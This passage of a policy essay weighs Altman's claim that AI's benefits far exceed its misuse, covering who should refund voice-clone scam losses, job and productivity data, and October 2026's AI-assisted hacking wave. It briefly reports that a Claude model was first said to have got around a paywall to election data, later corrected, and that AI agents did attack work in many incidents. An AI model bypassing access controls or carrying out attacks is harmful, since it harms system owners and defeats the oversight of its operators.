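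Charging online platforms would address scams at an earlier stage. Scammers often find victims through social media and fake investment sites, according to AARP. A platform may now earn money from the advertisement that starts a fraud, but it would check its advertisers more carefully if it had to contribute to refunds. Other governments have moved in this direction. In February 2025, Australia passed a law that allows for anti-scam duties on banks, telephone companies and digital platforms, with large fines for those that neglect them. In November 2025, EU negotiators agreed that a platform that knows about fraudulent content and leaves it up should have to repay the banks that refund the victims. The EU approach has the advantage of making platforms pay only when they fail to act.

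This would work well for fake investment advertisements, which cause large losses. It would work less well for the phone call in the example, because the social network only hosted a young man's video. The telephone company is a better candidate to pay if it let the thief display a false number.

Making AI developers pay responds most directly to Altman's remark, because the companies that profit from wide access would cover some of the losses it causes. Developers would then have reason to check that people had agreed to have their voices copied, put a hidden marker in synthetic speech, and block customers who appear to be running scams. These measures need not take AI away from honest users. OpenAI held back the general release of a voice-cloning tool in 2024 because it feared misuse, and this caused no obvious major loss of AI's benefits.

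Holding AI developers liable would be difficult because a court would need to know whose model the thief had used, and it is seldom possible to tell from a cloned voice on a phone call. A sensible thief would choose a free model that runs on a home computer, where no company monitors its use and there may be none to sue. Liability would then fall mostly on developers that keep good records, which are probably the ones doing the least harm, and it might discourage them from keeping those records.

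A levy on AI companies avoids that problem because nobody has to trace a particular call. The sums look manageable, since the FBI's figure for AI-linked losses in 2025 is smaller than the $1 billion cyber-defence fund from which OpenAI had offered Australia credits, though the true losses could be many times larger. A flat levy doesn't reward companies for better safeguards, so it raises money without doing much to prevent scams. Charging less to companies with stronger safeguards would be better, if regulators could agree on how to grade them.

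OpenAI's actual contribution has been to prevention. In OpenAI's event recap, an employee, Stubbs, describes work with other technology companies and anti-scam organisations to disrupt criminal networks, and says the company also works with consumer groups to educate vulnerable people. In September it joined AARP in offering free workshops in ten American communities that teach people to use ChatGPT to spot scams. *OpenAI Brings AI Scam Training to Older Americans* (Puri, 2026) reports the workshops alongside the $7.748 billion in elder-fraud losses for 2025. *OpenAI Launches Road Tour to Educate Older Americans on AI* (Money Talks News, 2026) cites as one reason for them a new report that found older adults check fewer suspicious messages with AI.

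That training is useful, even if it also introduces older people to OpenAI's product. A chatbot is good at recognising a fake invoice, but it is less help with a phone call, when there is no message to paste. Training also leaves the people targeted to prevent scams themselves and to bear the loss when they can't.

Private insurance would let people share the risk in advance. An insurer could require precautions, such as a family password for emergencies or a call-back rule at a company, and charge less to customers who adopted them. This is probably the most practical answer for businesses, since many already buy cover for crime and hacking. It is a poor answer for households, because the people who most need a policy are among the least likely to buy one, and because potential victims would still bear the cost as a group through their premiums.

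Public funds could reimburse every victim, including those who paid in cryptocurrency and those whose bank had done nothing wrong. But they would also create the worst incentives, because if taxpayers refunded every scam, the bank, the platform and the developer could each spend less on prevention without bearing the losses. Public money makes the most sense as a last resort, for people with heavy losses and no other source of reimbursement.

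These arrangements can be combined. In the simplest version, banks would refund tricked customers first, as in Britain, and then recover part of the cost from a platform that ignored a warning or a developer whose safeguards were plainly inadequate. The woman who sent $8,000 to save her grandson would get her money back within a week or so, while companies that can afford lawyers argued over whose software copied his voice.

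## Whether AI does far more good than harm

Altman forecast that good uses of AI will exceed bad ones by "orders of magnitude", or at least a hundred to one, but he didn't say whether he meant the number of uses or their effects. The forecast is almost certainly true if he meant the number, but very uncertain if he meant the effects.

### Counting acts or adding up their effects

Suppose people use an AI system a million times for something helpful, such as rewriting a letter or repairing a spreadsheet, and each use is worth $10 to them. Criminals use the same system for a hundred frauds that each cost victims $500,000. The helpful uses are worth $10 million in total and the frauds cost $50 million, so the harm is five times the benefit, even though helpful uses outnumber frauds 10,000 to one. For the benefit to be a hundred times the harm, each helpful use would have to be worth $5,000.

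A count can also make harm look larger than it is. The music-streaming service Deezer said in *AI music toggle lets users filter content* (2026) that it receives nearly 90,000 fully AI-generated tracks a day, more than half of all uploads on peak days. These tracks account for only 1–3% of streams. Someone who dislikes AI music could count each upload as a bad act and reach tens of thousands a day, even though hardly anybody hears most of the tracks.

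Altman's phrase about what people "will do" seems to refer to the number of acts, and read that way, his claim is hard to dispute. OpenAI reported 1.2 billion weekly users in its *DevDay 2026 Recap*. If each user got one useful answer a week, that would make about 62 billion good acts a year. In 2025, the FBI received 22,364 complaints that mentioned AI. Even if the true number of AI-enabled crimes were a thousand times higher, the good acts would outnumber them by more than 2,500 to one.

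But Altman used the forecast to justify refusing a trade, and whether a trade is worth making depends on the value of each side. He therefore needs the claim about effects, and nobody has measured those effects. As a rough estimate, benefits a hundred times the $893 million in AI-linked losses that Americans reported to the FBI would be about $89 billion a year. If 100 million Americans used AI, each would have to gain about $17 a week, which seems quite possible for anyone who uses it at work. If the true losses were ten times the reported ones, each would have to gain about $170 a week, and most people probably don't gain that much. This estimate also compares all of AI's benefits with only one kind of harm.

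Rare events could completely change the answer. The hijacked network that Amodei feared might cost hundreds of billions of dollars, which is more than AI-linked fraud would cost in two centuries at the 2025 rate. Altman refuses to accept catastrophes, but they could still happen, and leaving them out makes the ratio of good to harm look better.

### TechSpot's list

TechSpot responded to Altman's forecast by listing bad things that AI had already caused: mass job losses, pollution and noise from data centres, their demand for power and water, copyright infringement, plagiarism, a shortage of computer memory, "internet slop" and the loss of critical thinking. The site found concrete benefits harder to list, saying that most were in science and many were small and experimental. It said AI could predict the weather more accurately, "which is nice", and perhaps a cure for cancer would come later.

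Most of these harms are not misuse. Data centre noise is an unintended side effect, and an employer who replaces a clerk with software is using the product as its maker intended. Altman compared the good and bad things that people *do* with AI, so his ratio, read literally, leaves out much of what TechSpot's readers were complaining about. TechSpot's broader accounting is the better way to judge a technology, but it has to count the benefits just as broadly, including, for instance, the wages of the people who build the data centres.

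Those wages matter for the first item on the list, "mass job losses". Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (2026) reports that Goldman Sachs counted 208,000 layoffs that companies attributed to AI between May 2023 and October 2026. Goldman also estimated that construction employment tied to data centres was 319,000 jobs above its trend. A new job for an electrician does little to help a laid-off graphic designer, and the layoff count leaves out people whom companies never hired because of AI. Still, the country's unemployment rate was 4.0% in November, so "mass job losses" was an exaggeration.

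The evidence is more worrying for young people, though economists disagree. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, in an August 2026 paper whose title begins "No Widespread Displacement", found that employment among Americans aged 22 to 25 in the most AI-exposed jobs was 19% below that of their peers. Statistics Canada, according to Head Topics' *StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving youth hiring decline* (2026), found that youth hiring had also fallen in jobs with little exposure to AI, which suggests another cause. Lichtenberg (2026), in *AI's boost to the U.S. economy is nearing its peak, Goldman says*, reports a further warning sign from Goldman, which found that employment in American industries outside manufacturing grew more slowly where more firms used AI. That is a correlation, and struggling industries may have been quicker to try AI to cut costs.

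TechSpot's claim about "loss of critical thinking" is harder to check. It could be right, but nobody has shown it yet. Education Week's *Is AI Good or Bad for Learning? The Answer Isn't So Simple* (2026) reports that Stanford researchers reviewed 1,686 papers on AI in education and found only 52 that could test cause and effect. Students generally learned more when AI explained things or set them practice than when it did the work for them, but neither use helped consistently.

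### Benefits, and who needed access to produce them

TechSpot was too dismissive of AI weather forecasting. Google DeepMind's hurricane model makes three-day forecasts that are on average as good as earlier models' two-day ones, AFP reported in *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots* (2026). That gives people in a storm's path another day to prepare. Michael Lowry found in *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition* (2026) that through 6 September the model had also predicted the paths of that season's storms more accurately than the US National Hurricane Center's official forecasts, by up to 30% at five days.

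The remark about small and experimental results in science was soon out of date. On 6 October, the day TechSpot published it, OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a famous open problem about how closely computers can approximate the answers to hard optimisation problems. *The Mathocalypse* (2026), by the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, describes the result. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof he had found with Claude of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026), in Understanding AI, covers that proof. Both proofs are hard to put a price on and may earn no money for decades, but they still belong on a list of AI's benefits.

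These successes support Altman's position less than they seem to, because he was defending wide access. Google DeepMind built the hurricane model, and government forecasters use it. An employee of a San Francisco laboratory found the proof of the Riemann hypothesis with the laboratory's own AI, which is close to the arrangement Altman called unacceptable. Both benefits could have come without any public use of chatbots, so neither is a reason to tolerate scams.

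Other discoveries did depend on access. In November three computer scientists, Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song, published a faster guaranteed method for finding the cheapest way to connect a network, a problem that had been open for decades. They credited the main ideas to one of OpenAI's public models, as Aaronson recounts in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026). Most of what Altman has in mind is presumably ordinary people getting help with code, letters and medical questions. TechSpot left these uses out. Each is small and nobody writes news stories about them, but across a billion people a week they may do more good than all the science.

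### The hacks of October

Three weeks after Altman declined to promise a world without major hacks, security experts were calling the month "Black October". *‘The assertion that the AI is an autonomous being is insane’* (Lake, 2026) describes a wave of incidents at AI developers, government agencies and private companies. The most important involved two flaws in PHP, the programming language behind an estimated 70% of websites. Researchers had used AI to find the flaws, which were about ten years old and could let an attacker take control of the computer running a website.

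The researchers had planned to get the repair into use before they announced the problem, but *The Hackening* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the secret came out more than six hours early. It quotes Dan Lorenc explaining why his team had shipped repaired versions of PHP ahead of time. Lorenc said his team had also found the same flaw independently on the night it first heard that something was coming. A hostile team could probably have done the same. On 21 October the US cybersecurity agency had seen no attacks that used the flaws. By 26 October it had, and it gave civilian federal agencies three days to fix their systems.

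It is hard to say whether this counts as a good or a harm. Any criminal could have discovered the flaws, and AI helped well-meaning people find them first. But it also started a race that some website owners were bound to lose. Junfeng Yang, a computer scientist at Columbia University, told Lake that AI makes old flaws easier to find and exploit, while defence has "not sped up".

*Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* (Clubic, 2026) reports that more than 100,000 software vulnerabilities had been recorded in 2026 by mid-November, over twice the total for 2025. VulnCheck, a security firm, attributes most of the increase to AI and finds that the share attackers exploit has stayed near 1.4%. At that rate, the number of exploited flaws would have risen from fewer than 700 in 2025 to about 1,400 in 2026.

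*AI Hacking Incidents* (2026), an online record of published reports, lists 177 attacks in 2026 up to 17 November in which attackers used or probably used AI, compared with 80 in 2025 and 27 in 2024. AI did at least part of the attack work itself, rather than only assisting a person, in 79 of the 2026 cases and 13 of the 2025 cases. This fits Forlini's description of hackers turning into "AI agent babysitters" in *Powerful new AI models are behind a growing wave of cyber attacks* (2026). The record's compilers warn that they count only what somebody noticed and wrote up. Many people were looking in 2026, and only 57 of the 289 cases since 2023 were reported by more than one independent publisher.

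Some of October's incidents also turned out to be smaller than they first appeared, or had little to do with AI. Lake attributes several to human error. In one case, Anthropic said a Claude model had got around a paywall to reach election data in Georgia, then confirmed that the model had used the state's public website without bypassing anything.

Even so, the damage was serious enough that more victims needed help than security firms could take on. The News International's *Cyber firms turn away hack victims as AI-powered attacks surge* (2026) reports that Sygnia, an Israeli firm that helps companies after a break-in, reached full capacity on 29 October as a cryptocurrency company, an American ransomware victim and several others called at once. Other firms were turning victims away too. A company that can't get help stays offline longer and loses more, so twice as many attacks can do more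 than twice as much harm. Altman's ratio could therefore get worse even if good and bad uses of AI grew at the same pace.

### Marcus's verdict and Slok's doubts

On 24 October Gary Marcus, who had mocked the interview in a post, published a longer essay, *Will Generative AI do more harm than good?* (Marcus, 2026). It concludes that "it's not hard to make the argument" that generative AI has been a net detriment to society. The essay does not mention Altman's remark, and Marcus had been asking the question since a public debate about ChatGPT in March 2023.

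Marcus's list of harms overlaps with TechSpot's but includes more deliberate abuse: fake pornography of real people, phishing, disinformation, surveillance, and governments' influence over what chatbots tell people. His list ends with the wave of hacks. Marcus acknowledges some weak points in his argument. The effects on jobs have "mercifully" been more modest than some expected, friends have got a lot out of AI for coding, and Jason Clinton, the Anthropic security executive whose warning Marcus endorses, thought the worst would last about 18 months.

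Marcus relies on a single economist, Torsten Slok of the investment firm Apollo Global Management, for evidence on AI's benefits. Slok had just written in Apollo's *No Signs of AI Payoff Outside the Tech Sector* that AI had delivered "zero financial payoff to corporate America outside of tech". Lichtenberg reports that inflation-adjusted revenue per worker and profit margins were rising at the seven biggest technology companies but flat across the other 493 in the S&P 500 share index, and that a Federal Reserve measure of productivity showed no lift from AI. Slok thought that ordinary companies were starting to see AI as a cost to control.

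Flat margins alone would prove little, because if every insurer uses AI to handle claims more cheaply, competition may force them to pass the whole saving on to customers, leaving profits unchanged. Flat revenue per worker and flat productivity are harder to dismiss, and official figures are broadly similar. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics reported in *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent* (2026) that output per hour was growing at the low end of its range over the past two years. But none of these measures includes the value of a free answer that helps someone at home understand a blood test. Marcus's evidence shows that the gains had not reached most companies' accounts, but it does not show that AI had done more harm than good.

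Slok is also less gloomy than the essay suggests. A month later he appeared on the economist Laurence Kotlikoff's podcast, and Kotlikoff (2026), in *Torsten Slok Is Cautiously Bullish On AI*, found Slok much the more optimistic of the two. Kotlikoff writes that AI was essentially the only thing driving American growth. But much of that growth came from investment, and building a data centre adds to economic output whether or not anyone later puts it to good use. Goldman's chief economist, Jan Hatzius, expected the investment to raise productivity and profits eventually, partly by disrupting jobs in ways that would hurt in the short run.

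Marcus and Altman could both be right, because Marcus was judging the record so far and Altman was predicting the future. They could also both be wrong. If AI's benefits turn out to be ten times its harms, it will have been a splendid invention, but Altman's forecast will have been too high by a factor of ten. The evidence from 2026 fits the broad range between the two men's claims better than it fits either claim. Even a large net benefit would leave open whether spending a bit more on prevention was worthwhile.

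### Why zero misuse is the wrong target

Altman's better argument is that societies put up with some misuse of every widely available technology, and it doesn't depend on the ratio of good to harm. Criminals have always used telephones for fraud, yet few people think the phone company should vet each call. Encrypted messaging protects drug dealers along with everyone else. Preventing all misuse of these technologies would mean monitoring or restricting everyone who uses them properly.

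The economist Gary Becker made this argument in general terms in *Crime and Punishment* (1968). Preventing crime costs money, and past a certain point preventing one more offence costs more than the harm it would cause, so the best achievable number of crimes is seldom zero. Patrick McKenzie, who writes about the payments industry, applied the same reasoning to fraud in *The optimal amount of fraud is non-zero* (2022). A shop could eliminate card fraud by refusing cards, but it would lose legitimate sales. Neither was writing about Altman, but their arguments support his refusal of the "zero scams" trade better than his own defence did.

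Altman's earlier hope that good AI would counteract the bad is another reason for tolerance. Axios noted that he offered it in place of support for stronger outside regulation. The PHP flaws are a partial example, because defenders found them first. Yang thought that AI might eventually install repairs automatically, which would remove much of the attackers' advantage. It is less clear how AI would counteract fake pornography.

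Becker's reasoning is inconvenient for Altman, though, because it makes the total ratio of good to harm nearly irrelevant. Suppose AI brings $100 billion of benefits and $1 billion of harm, the hundredfold ratio Altman needs. A rule that costs $200 million and prevents half the harm is worth having, because it saves $500 million. A second rule that prevents the other half but costs $20 billion in lost benefits is not worth having. The ratio is the same in both cases, so a legislator can't use it to decide which rule to pass. People who accept the general defence of tolerating misuse still have to examine each safeguard separately.

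### People who never agreed to the risk

Adding up benefits and harms also hides that they happen to different people. Someone who gets a bad answer from a chatbot has at least chosen to use it, but someone whose hospital runs its website on PHP didn't choose the risk and can't avoid it by staying away from AI. Altman includes both when he says that "the world" should accept some bad things.

A case in the philosopher T. M. Scanlon's *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998) shows why this might matter. A worker called Jones is trapped in the transmitter room of a television station, receiving painful electric shocks. Rescuing him at once would interrupt a World Cup match for a very large audience. Scanlon thinks the station should cut the broadcast, however many people are watching, because no viewer has a complaint anywhere near as serious as Jones's. A retired person who loses their savings could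 likewise say that, of a million people who each got $10 worth of help with a letter, none would have had as serious a complaint if they had gone without it.

Altman has a good answer to this. Jones is already suffering, whereas nobody knows in advance whom a scammer will reach. If everybody gains from AI and runs the same small risk, each person may have good reason to accept that risk, much as people accept living near roads. But the risk isn't the same for everybody. A widow of eighty who has never opened ChatGPT has more savings for a criminal to steal than a student who uses it every day, and she benefits less from AI.

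Requiring everyone's consent would be too much. Restricting AI also imposes on people without their consent, including the small firm that could have used it and the patient who wanted a second opinion. If each person had a veto, society could neither release the technology nor hold it back. But people can reasonably demand that somebody answerable to them set the terms, and the voluntary White House accord fell well short of that. Jacob Coxon, the former Anthropic researcher, had accused the companies of "gambling with our lives", as quoted by Quiroz-Gutierrez. Coxon meant catastrophe, which Altman also rejects, but the complaint about who decides to take the risk applies to smaller harms too.

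Holding companies accountable after harm occurs can partly make up for the lack of consent. Joseph Steinberg, a cybersecurity consultant, told Lake that the owners of an AI that goes out and hacks should be criminally responsible because they take its profits. Criminal liability seems excessive for an honest mistake, but a company that exposes strangers to a risk without asking them has a weak case for denying responsibility if the harm occurs.

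### Harm that nobody can undo

Financial losses are the easiest harms to weigh against AI's benefits, because later gains can make up for them. A bank can refund $8,000, but no later benefit will make strangers forget a medical diagnosis that hackers have published, or delete every copy of a fake pornographic video of a schoolgirl.

The economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher gave a reason for extra caution in such cases. Their 1974 paper, *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, was about choices such as whether to build on wild land. They showed that when people can't reverse a decision and expect to know more later, waiting has a value that a simple comparison of expected costs and benefits leaves out.

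Irreversible losses occur on both sides. People can die because a hurricane forecast came a day late, just as they can die because hackers shut down a hospital. So the argument doesn't support delaying AI in general. It works best against releases that a company can't take back. A developer can switch off a hosted chatbot in an afternoon, but it can't recall copies of a model that people have downloaded. Altman did not distinguish between these two kinds of release when he argued for access in his remarks to Politico.

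The argument also supports temporarily withholding particular AI abilities. If Clinton is right that the worst of the hacking will last about 18 months, reserving the strongest hacking tools during that time for the people who maintain software like PHP would hardly affect ordinary chatbot users.
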